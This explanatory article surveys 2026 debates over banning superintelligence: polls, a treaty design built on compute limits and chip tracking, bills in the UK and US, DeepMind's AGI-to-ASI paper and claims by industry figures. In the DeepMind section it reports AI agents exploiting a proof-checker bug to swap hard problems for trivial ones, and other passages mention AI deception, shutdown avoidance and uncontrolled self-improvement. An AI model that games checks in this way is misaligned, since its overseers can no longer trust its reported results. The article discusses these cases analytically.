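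Overall, 73% of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause. Those were the two most popular approaches among people who scored lowest on a quiz about what AI can do, yet 39% of them supported unrestricted development. Some respondents may therefore have agreed with whatever they were offered.

Of the people who scored highest on the quiz, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. This difference may not show that people become more cautious as they learn more. The quiz asked whether AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so it partly tested whether respondents had heard the arguments for worrying. People who described themselves as having advanced or expert knowledge were more likely than others to favour development.

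The sponsor wanted a particular result, but pollsters without that interest found similar attitudes to regulation. In an April 2025 Quinnipiac University poll, which the institute cites, 69% of adults said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The public's caution is probably real, though the exact share who would support a prohibition is much less certain.

### A design for a prohibition

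The statement does not cover enforcement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, sets out a plan for it. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the paper. They think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it.

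AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms, so their treaty would restrict both. Nobody could train a model with more than $10^{24}$ floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that a computer performs. Training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Some existing models are already above the upper limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about $5 \times 10^{24}$. People could keep using models that had already been trained.

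A limit on computing power would not hold for long by itself. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold every year. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{24}$ operations today would take

$$\frac{10^{24}}{3^{n}}$$

after $n$ years. In a little over four years that falls to $10^{22}$, below which nobody would be watching. A single invention can do a lot of this at once, as the transformer did when it cut the requirement by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

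Governments would detect violations mainly by tracking chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised processors that come from a concentrated supply chain. They would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through sales records, intelligence, electricity use and whistleblowers. Outside monitored sites, nobody could legally gather more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need roughly two to four years to perform $10^{24}$ operations, so a hidden cluster of legal size would be too slow for frontier training. Inside monitored sites, inspectors would check that chips were running existing models and not training new ones.

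Banned research is harder to detect because much of it needs little equipment. The plan relies on the fact that few people can do this research, probably thousands or tens of thousands, so governments could interview them. Inspectors would also check the training runs they approved for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had been doing banned research.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council. A country that broke the rules, or refused to join and tried to build superintelligence, would face diplomatic pressure, export controls and sanctions. If those failed, coalition members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work. Scher and colleagues compare such disruption to past interventions against weapons programmes, so it presumably includes sabotage and perhaps air strikes.

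The restrictions might last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting them include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement among researchers on which methods work, and a single development project under global monitoring. These make the statement's first condition somewhat more specific, but they do not include public buy-in.

The treaty would also stop far more than superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research, because superintelligence might follow within months. Thezvi had written that if opponents of the statement were right that superintelligence was further off, any reasonable version of the prohibition would hardly affect AI development for the next few years. The disagreement is about how much warning governments would have. They can wait until superintelligence is close if AI approaches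 it gradually, but if automated research could make the remaining progress in months, they have to halt development well before that point, and most of what they prohibit will be harmless.

### Bills in Britain and the United States

British politicians took up the idea early. In December 2025 a minister wrote that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On 29 January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium at the request of Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a former Labour minister (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt argued that Britain had helped negotiate treaties on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and land mines, and could do so again. The government answered that the best protection was for Britain to become a world leader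 in AI, according to Hersey's *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (2026).

On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. Under the bill, anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed a superintelligence could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. It would also be an offence to automate AI research if the AI had a material influence on the direction of the research, unless a person had approved each main stage in advance. Altman and Zuckerberg had both described AI that helps to improve AI as the way to superintelligence, so this rule would restrict how their companies could pursue it.

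More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and seek a global treaty. The government declined, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring narrower measures on national security. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* (Pinsent Masons) notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without government support.

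Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. In September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban superintelligence, with penalties including prison terms of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty". Unlike the statement, the bill would make the ban permanent. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

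Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but it had little chance in a Republican Congress, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

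### The problem of definition

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the October statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that any version precise enough to enforce would be much less pleasant to sign. Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of "AI 2027", similarly thought that people could agree on the aim first and work out plans afterwards. Ball answered that child labour was far easier to regulate. He said he would have kept quiet about a demand never to build superintelligence, but the condition about safety worried him because he did not see how existing research could continue under it.

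Tegmark is right about campaigns, but someone eventually has to write the law. An inspector can check a child's age, but nobody can inspect a superintelligence before it exists, and inspecting it afterwards may be too late. Each drafter has therefore had to restrict something that comes before superintelligence.

| Proposal | What counts as superintelligence | What it restricts before that point |
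|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | AI that can far outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks" | Nothing specified |
| Scher and colleagues | AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks" | Training above $10^{24}$ operations; research on more capable general AI |
| ControlAI | AI that can seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the state | Skills such as hacking and manipulation; automated AI research |
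| Sanders and Casar | AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or disempower humanity | All advanced AI development, until a new department has rules |

The British definition concerns power, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and it is a poor match for the usual meaning of superintelligence. It might include a program that was brilliant at hacking and useless at everything else, and it would exclude a machine that surpassed every scientist but posed no threat to the state.

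The American summary has the opposite problem, because "match or exceed" covers AGI and perhaps products already on sale. On 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, which Brockman said might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). When the sponsors unveiled the bill three weeks later, Cappelletti described the banned system as one that "exceeds human cognitive ability", a definition that might leave AGI legal. But the bill would also ban AI with "precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive people. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. That is a fair criticism of a bill with superintelligence in its title, though the sponsors might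 answer that today's AI is dangerous enough to stop.

A limit on computing power is the clearest of these rules. It would sometimes stop a harmless model and might miss a dangerous one. Speed limits have the same defect, and people accept them because police can measure speed but not recklessness. The difficulty of defining superintelligence is therefore a reason to draft the rules carefully, but it gives little support to the claim that the concept is meaningless.

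### Power and China

Ball's larger objection was that stopping superintelligence would require global coordination, and that the body in charge of that coordination would itself be dangerous. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed. Thezvi summed up their fear as a "global organization with essentially unchecked power".

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the powers they propose, especially the power to track researchers. They suggest narrow legal authority, shared control and transparency as safeguards. But they mainly argue that the alternative is worse, because if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in the world. This argument is persuasive to people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who don't expect it at all will see only the surveillance.

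Another objection is that if America stops, China will build superintelligence first. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that AI was a race the United States was winning, and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" it. Scher and colleagues largely agree that stopping alone would be dangerous. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, so they would start with a joint agreement. They concede that this agreement would also give up America's lead.

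Browne (2026), in a commentary published by the defence think tank RUSI, argues that no state gains from a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty, so all governments should be able to agree on a prohibition. The argument works for governments that believe superintelligence would be uncontrollable, but a government that trusts its own engineers to control it would see an advantage in building it, and might see the treaty as a way to hold back rivals. A small precedent is the agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, which Xi Jinping personally requested from President Biden, according to Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed the statement. But that agreement did not require either country to give up an industry.

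This objection applies more strongly to the Sanders bill than to the treaty, because the bill would pause American development first and pursue agreements with other countries afterwards. Casar replied to industry critics that no other industry can rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address the objection about China.

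### Hype

Some critics think the campaign helps the companies it opposes. Axios mentions the view that "doomerism", the belief that AI may destroy humanity, is a form of hype for the AI industry. The October announcement does report that leading experts believe superintelligence is less than ten years away, a claim AI companies could use to attract investors.

Still, asking governments to outlaw a product would be a strange way to market it. The heads of the leading laboratories signed a warning in 2023 that committed them to nothing, but the institute could not list any of them as signatories when it called for a prohibition. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the statement, remembers hearing people there say that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" or the public would not let them build it. A company worried about losing public permission gains little from 70,000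 signatures against its main goal.

The statement largely assumes that the companies' forecasts are right, and whether that matters depends on how governments respond. Krishnan opposed the statement even though he did not expect AGI soon, let alone superintelligence. If he is right, a narrow prohibition would cost almost nothing, because it would ban something companies could not yet build. The MIRI treaty and the Sanders bill would immediately stop companies from training ordinary frontier models, which would be expensive even if superintelligence turned out to be impossible. A sceptic could therefore sign the statement and still have good reason to vote against the bill.

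## January to November 2026: new results, and how developers and critics revised their views

While its rivals adopted the word "superintelligence", Google DeepMind mostly kept talking about AGI. In June 2026, fourteen of its researchers, including co-founder Shane Legg, published *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long paper on what might follow AGI. They write that human-level AGI has gone from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations.

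### DeepMind's definition

The DeepMind paper defines AGI as a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as one that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks. Its suggested minimum for superintelligence is to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to finish about ten times faster. This is a much higher standard than Bostrom's, which only requires beating the best individuals. A machine that matched experts at everything would fall somewhere between the paper's definitions of AGI and superintelligence.

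Genewein and colleagues limit the imaginary experts to the technology of 2010 because better tools make people more capable, and in the extreme case people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with people who use AI has the same problem, and fixing a date is a simple way to avoid it.

The paper also has an answer to the objection that intelligence is not one quantity. In 2007 Legg and Marcus Hutter, another of the authors, proposed a score for any agent $\pi$:

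$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\mu$ is a task, $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the reward the agent can expect from it, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum runs over every task a computer could pose and gives simpler tasks more weight. A task that takes ten more bits to describe than another gets 1/1,024 as much weight.

In principle, this gives Kevin Kelly's squirrel and octopus each a score. But nobody can compute the score exactly, and different weights might reverse the ranking of two animals. Genewein and colleagues use it only as a guide. It shows that a single scale of intelligence is possible, which is a fair reply to someone who calls the idea meaningless. It doesn't show that this scale measures what people care about. The comparison with a decade of expert work is easier to understand, but nobody could run that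 experiment either.

### Four routes and seven obstacles

One route to superintelligence is to continue current trends in hardware, spending and algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, developers spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms make the same hardware go about three times as far. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to 10, so ten years of growth would increase effective computing power ten billion times. Even if spending stopped growing, the cost of computing for a given AI task would fall at least fourfold a year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They warn that newer models might need much more computing power, which would use up some of the savings.

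Another route is a change in how developers build AI, which the paper describes as nearly impossible to forecast. A third is a large group of AGIs that divide up work as a company does, none of which would have to be cleverer than a person. This route resembles Patel's point to Sutskever about copies, and it could lead to superintelligence even if individual systems stop improving at the human level.

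The last route is recursive self-improvement, which the paper divides into three kinds. AI can write better code and design better chips for its successors. It can generate training data, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. Groups of AIs can also specialise and use the resources they save to grow. Developers may follow all four routes at once.

Genewein and colleagues list seven obstacles, and treat the size of each as an open question.

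| Obstacle | How it could slow progress | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Models need more good text than people write | Simulations, practice and the models' own best work |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy can't keep growing as fast | Income from AI; more efficient systems |
| Limits of neural networks | Current methods may never reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
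| Harder research | The easy discoveries run out | AI researchers that developers can copy |
| Abstraction | Models may only recombine concepts that people invented | Learning from raw data; large groups of AIs |
| Evaluation | Nobody has a good way to grade general ability above the human level | AI that helps to write and check tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, public anger or regulation | Competition between companies and countries |

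They think the growing difficulty of research may be a minor obstacle. Keeping computer chips improving at their traditional rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and training people takes years. If AI could do the research, tenfold annual growth in effective computing power would supply 18 times as many researchers in about fifteen months. They acknowledge that this would speed up only the thinking, and that experiments would still take time.

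To illustrate the problem of abstraction, they imagine training a modern model on as much text as models get today, but only on science from before Newton. They doubt that it could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the concept of gravitation. That seems right, but the test is hard. People needed centuries of observation to develop the theory, and a model that could run its own experiments might do better than one that only reads.

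Evaluation, already the weak point of Zuckerberg's 2025 plan for self-improving AI, may be the most serious of the seven obstacles. The paper describes a study in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Some agents copied the trick, while others tried to warn the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Mathematics should be one of the easiest fields for checking answers, so grading a system's general intelligence is likely to be much harder.

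### Zuckerberg's "The Future is for Everyone"

In his 2025 letter, Zuckerberg had written that superintelligence was in sight. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, he predicted that people would be using it "in the next few years". He expected it to be mainly a tool for invention and to bring faster growth and more employment over time.

Zuckerberg's evidence is mostly anecdotal. His AI agent plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake at weekends. His eight-year-old can spend an evening coding her ideas and making videos that would once have taken him months, if he could have made them at all. Researchers at Meta are using AI to generate new crystal structures for its glasses. He mentions "recent statistics" on jobs without identifying them, and he repeats the history of farming from his earlier letter. The anecdotes are good examples of useful software,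 and the crystals may count as invention, but they provide little evidence of how close superintelligence is.

He has a new argument about jobs. He says computing power will always be finite, so using it for one thing means giving up another. If AI can invent extremely valuable things, it will make more sense to use it for that than to automate existing work. Economists make a similar argument about trade, and it gives a reason why people might still have jobs. It gives less reason to expect good pay, because few employers will pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same work. If that cost falls fourfold each year, which is DeepMind's rate, work that takes $50,000 of computing today would take about $50 in five years.

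Zuckerberg also sees a danger in recursive self-improvement, because a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt and so become more powerful than everyone else combined. He wants companies to give such systems enough computing power to stay competitive, but to commit a significant majority of their computing power to what people ask for.

His own figure shows why that might not work. If self-improving AI got 10% of the computers and made them 100 times as efficient, it would have 10 units of effective computing power to everyone else's 0.9, or about 92% of the total. People would keep most of the intelligence only if companies quickly passed the improvements on to the other 90% of the computers, so Zuckerberg's proposal depends more on who gets the new software than on who has the hardware.

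The essay commits Meta's board to approving the safety criteria for releasing models and reviewing whether each release meets them. Outsiders could track this commitment, and it is more than Meta offered in 2025. But Zuckerberg acknowledges that he controls the company, and a board has limited independence from a controlling shareholder.

### Clark, Wang and the mathematical proofs

On 17 October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that "the singularity is here". He uses the word for a period in which AI drastically speeds up science and technology (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). He predicted that science as a whole would move faster in the coming years, bringing great wealth and potentially great danger.

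Clark relied heavily on examples from mathematics. AI had helped to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a proof of "finite-time blowup", meaning that under an outside force a solution can become infinite after a limited time. Clark's other examples included the Jacobian conjecture and several problems posed by Paul Erdős. The conjecture held that certain polynomial maps can always be reversed by another polynomial map. A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that this is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that anyone could verify the counterexample extremely quickly but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it.

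Outside mathematics, Clark mentioned viruses that researchers had designed with AI, largely AI-designed drugs in trials, and AI that operates laboratory equipment. He also said Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

The proofs are strong evidence that AI can do original work at the frontier of a science, but weaker evidence that science as a whole has sped up. Clark himself said that for half a century most countries had needed more and more researchers for each new idea, so AI has to reverse that trend before the overall pace rises. Producing ten times as much code also doesn't mean making ten times as much progress. Clark's more careful statement, that 2026 brought the first signs that AI may be capable of frontier science, fits his evidence better than his announcement of the singularity does.

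A month later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard formula overestimates the count by only about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error can never grow much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to. Alpöge wrote that he had guided Claude through the proof, but that it then "began to leave me in awe" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

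Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta Superintelligence Labs, responded on 22 November with a post declaring that "superintelligence is arriving". In the post, quoted at length in The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026), he called proving the Riemann hypothesis the greatest intellectual feat in history. He argued that AI research is much less demanding, so models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of it and will be superhuman at improving themselves. He expected the same in biology, economics and weapons research. He wrote that the obstacle is no longer intelligence but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Lichtenberg, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, 2026).

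This assumes that a system able to do the hardest intellectual work can also do anything easier. Chess programs show why that assumption is unsafe, since they beat the best human players but can't do many simpler tasks. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can often check it. An AI researcher has to choose which experiments to run with scarce computing power, and may wait weeks to learn whether the choice was good. Wang's conclusion about AI research may well be right, but measurements of AI doing that research would be better evidence for it than a proof about prime numbers.

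The obstacles Wang sees remaining are also close to the ones Narayanan and Kapoor had emphasised. Wang calls them plumbing, but Narayanan and Kapoor think such work takes decades. The two sides disagree more about how long the work will take than about what is missing.

Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or of a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than they are. That number is no more meaningful than Masayoshi Son's figure of ten thousand, but the concern doesn't depend on it. Wang also criticised people in the industry who regard superintelligence as inevitable and see safety as the only problem left.

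The post alarmed people in both American parties. Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for Barack Obama, called it madness, and the conservative broadcaster Megyn Kelly asked how many more such warnings the country needed. Wang answered that "this path is not inevitable" and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months. Meta still expected capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from the roughly $100 billion its plans had implied a year earlier.

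### The Remote Labor Index

The proofs concern a few extremely hard problems. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) provides a broader measure. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients have paid professionals to do, and counts how often judges find the AI's result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time when the index came out. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

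That is more than a sixteenfold rise in 13 months on work that people pay for, which makes it harder to dismiss than a chatbot's exam score. But in the same month as the Riemann proof, Fable 5.2 still did worse than the professional on 59% of the projects. This is a good reason not to judge a system's general ability by its best result.

The index leaves out a lot of work, because it covers freelance projects with a brief and a finished product. These are quite different from jobs in which someone has to deal with colleagues, notice that the plan is wrong or be present in person. The index counts only successes, so a nearly acceptable design scores the same as a useless one. It also doesn't measure adoption. A client who doesn't know in advance which projects the AI will fail has to check all of them, and that may use up a good part of what the AI saves.

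It also can't detect superintelligence, because it compares AI with one professional and counts a brilliant result no more than an adequate one. A score of 100% would mean that AI could match professionals across these kinds of projects, which is closer to AGI and still far from DeepMind's standard of tens of thousands of experts.

### Narayanan's condition

Arvind Narayanan responded to the year's progress in a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul on 9 July, before the Riemann proof and the latest score on the index. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) maintains that the normal-technology view is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He and Kapoor had made a similar concession in a 2025 footnote, but now it was part of his main claim.

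He also said that people should take recursive self-improvement seriously, though Narayanan was "not losing sleep" over it. In his view, no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. This keeps the core of the 2025 argument, but it concerns jobs rather than what a laboratory could build.

Narayanan conceded that AI was already advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research, so his audience had to adapt sooner than the lawyers and journalists he had been advising. He expected the jobs of the future to be radically different, and argued that this was the best time to build skills that complement AI. Someone who instead rushes to get rich before those skills become worthless will have wasted the opportunity if AI turns out to amplify people. The advice is sensible if he is right about AI, but if AI replaces people, someone who spent those years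 building skills will have neither the money nor a use for the skills.

He ended with a vision of "co-superintelligence" between people and AI. Weston and Foerster (2025), at Meta's research laboratory FAIR, had used the term seven months earlier in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They called self-improving AI a goal "fraught with danger" and wanted developers to build systems that do AI research with people, so that both improve.

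Narayanan's use of the word is surprising, because he had called superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. He can use it consistently if the superhuman ability belongs to people and machines together, but that requires people to keep contributing something. Genewein and colleagues considered but set aside a definition that would test this, under which AI is superintelligent when it performs virtually as well alone as with help from a large group of people. Chess engines passed that point long ago. Alpöge's account suggests that he still contributed to the Riemann proof, though perhaps less and less.

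### Williams on direction and speed

The philosopher Dan Williams published *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) on the day of Wang's post. He divides what he calls the superintelligence perspective into three predictions: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, this will soon produce systems far more capable than the best people at virtually everything, and those systems will then transform the world very quickly. He accepts the direction of each prediction but doubts its speed and scale.

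He concedes a great deal on capabilities. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that the best models complete half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would take. This length has doubled about every seven months since 2019 (a little over threefold a year), but every three to four months since 2024 (eightfold to sixteenfold a year). METR also found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks nearly twice as fast as before, and that AI itself had probably caused most of the current acceleration.

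That is much better evidence for Wang's conclusion than the Riemann proof, because it concerns AI research directly. It also makes Narayanan's condition harder to apply. A doubled rate of progress might be an early stage of recursive self-improvement or a one-time gain that any very good research tool would produce. If each improvement in AI leads to a bigger one, there may never be a sudden break that everyone recognises as the discontinuity.

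Williams still has a general reason for doubt, which is that the largest and fastest transformation in history would be an extraordinary event, and such events are so rare that the evidence for one has to be very strong. He thinks the strongest arguments for scepticism show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and social change more gradual than believers expect. He doesn't regard any of these arguments as conclusive, and says that their inconclusiveness should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

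Williams gives an example of how forecasting from how rarely dramatic things happen, which is usually wise, can fail. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. Unlikely events sometimes happen, so one miss doesn't discredit the method. But it suggests that doubts about the speed of AI progress should rest more on specific obstacles, such as the time experiments take, than on a general sense that a prediction is too strange.

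### Watters against both

Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, rejected the choice between superintelligence and normal technology in a talk on 23 November. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) argues that people who predict catastrophe exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond. She grants that Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to counter such hype, but she thinks calling AI normal also makes it seem inevitable, as one more technological advance that people can only adapt to.

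Watters draws on the historian David Noble's *Forces of Production*, which examines the corporate and military interests behind the automation of American industry after the Second World War. Noble argued that engineers tried to meet the needs of the owners and government agencies they depended on, rather than simply following the science. If that is true of AI, asking how fast society will absorb it skips the questions of who chose this kind of AI and whether anyone else has to accept it.

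Her criticism is somewhat unfair to Narayanan, who compares AI with the industrial revolution and says that people should set clear boundaries on its use. She also still holds that AI does not work as advertised. The Remote Labor Index gives some support for this on ordinary paid work, but the mathematical proofs are hard to reconcile with the charge that people who expect superintelligence vastly exaggerate what AI can do. Her argument about choice doesn't depend on that charge, because a society can refuse a technology that works. The day before her talk, Wang, who runs one of the laboratories trying to build superintelligence, had also denied that it was inevitable.

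## September and October 2026: the US government renames AI "Super Intelligence"

The US government renamed existing AI "Super Intelligence" while developers and their critics were arguing about how close superintelligence was. *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'* (Kitson, 2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in late September 2026 that he planned to rename AI officially. He complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

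He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", with no option to keep the old name. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. More people had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence than voted in this poll, though neither group is a fair sample of the public.

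The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the change objects that the name "artificial intelligence" implies the tools merely copy human thinking. The objection has some merit, because "artificial" is ambiguous. Artificial light is real light, but artificial flowers aren't real flowers. The computer scientist John McCarthy used the name in a 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College, and the proposal did talk about making machines simulate intelligence. But "super" describes how good the intelligence is, rather than just where it comes from, and that description is false for most of the systems the new name covers.

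### The executive order

On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of the old terms for AI. *The government stops saying AI* (2026), from Inside the Suits, quotes the order as saying that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" those terms "in any applicable setting".

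The order applies to executive departments and agencies, not to Congress, the courts or the states. It covers letters, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants, and they have no deadline for adopting the new term. Private businesses, researchers and journalists can still say "AI", as Silverman (2026) pointed out in *Donald Trump moves to ban "AI"*.

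The renaming does not change any legal definition, because a president can tell agencies which words to use but cannot rewrite a statute by executive order. In *AI by any other name?*, the lawyer Dickey called the immediate change linguistic, since "Super Intelligence" for now covers exactly the systems that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence.

The order might still lead to a change in the law. It gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" and possible changes to the existing definition of AI. The law firm Wiley Rein expects the proposal to affect several laws, including those that authorise federal AI research and standards (*Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, 2026).

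Both of the obvious ways to write the definition have drawbacks. If Kratsios keeps the old definition, "super" will have no legal meaning. If he proposes one that fits the word, it will exclude nearly every system those laws now cover, and Congress will still need a name for those systems, presumably "artificial intelligence".

The White House openly wanted a more flattering name for AI. Spokesperson Liz Huston told Newsweek that the government should use one that reflects "the full promise and opportunities of this technology". Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand AI "amid calls to rein in its development".

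People who say that talk of superintelligence is promotional usually have to infer the motive. In this case, the government came close to stating it. That is good evidence about the government's use of the word, but it doesn't show why Sutskever or Bostrom used it, and Bostrom's book warned about the dangers of superintelligence.

### Why a spam filter can be "Super Intelligence"

The order takes its definition from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The definition sets no minimum level of ability. It describes such systems as taking in information about their surroundings, turning it into a model by automated analysis, and using the model to produce options for information or action.

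A simple spam filter shows how little this requires. Suppose that half of all incoming mail is spam, and that the filter has learned from old messages that the word "lottery" appears in 20% of spam and 0.1% of genuine mail. When a new message contains the word, the probability that it is spam is

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.2}{0.5\times 0.2+0.5\times 0.001}\approx 0.995$$

A person set the spam filter's objective, the filter built a model from past mail, and its prediction led to a decision that changed somebody's inbox by moving a message to the junk folder. On a plain reading, the filter meets every part of the definition, so it is "Super Intelligence" under the order, although it can only sort mail. A simpler filter that only checks messages against a hand-written list of banned words might not qualify, because it hasn't built a model of anything.

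The Statement on Superintelligence, by contrast, concerns AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Such a system would also count as "Super Intelligence" under the order, but almost everything else the term covers, including ChatGPT and chess programs, is far less capable.

The government's definition is too broad to use in a ban. Senator Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence is already open to the objection that it would cover products now on sale. If the bill used the order's definition, it would also ban spam filters.

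### The executives' accord

On the day of the order, technology executives signed a separate accord with Trump, which he later called the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The accord followed a White House summit, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

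*Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary framework under which the companies regulate themselves. The entertainment news site Deadline called it "morally binding". A company that publicly breaks a moral obligation may lose customers and staff, but nobody can fine it or take it to court for doing so. OpenAI had also publicly promised computing power to its Superalignment team, and it did not keep that promise.

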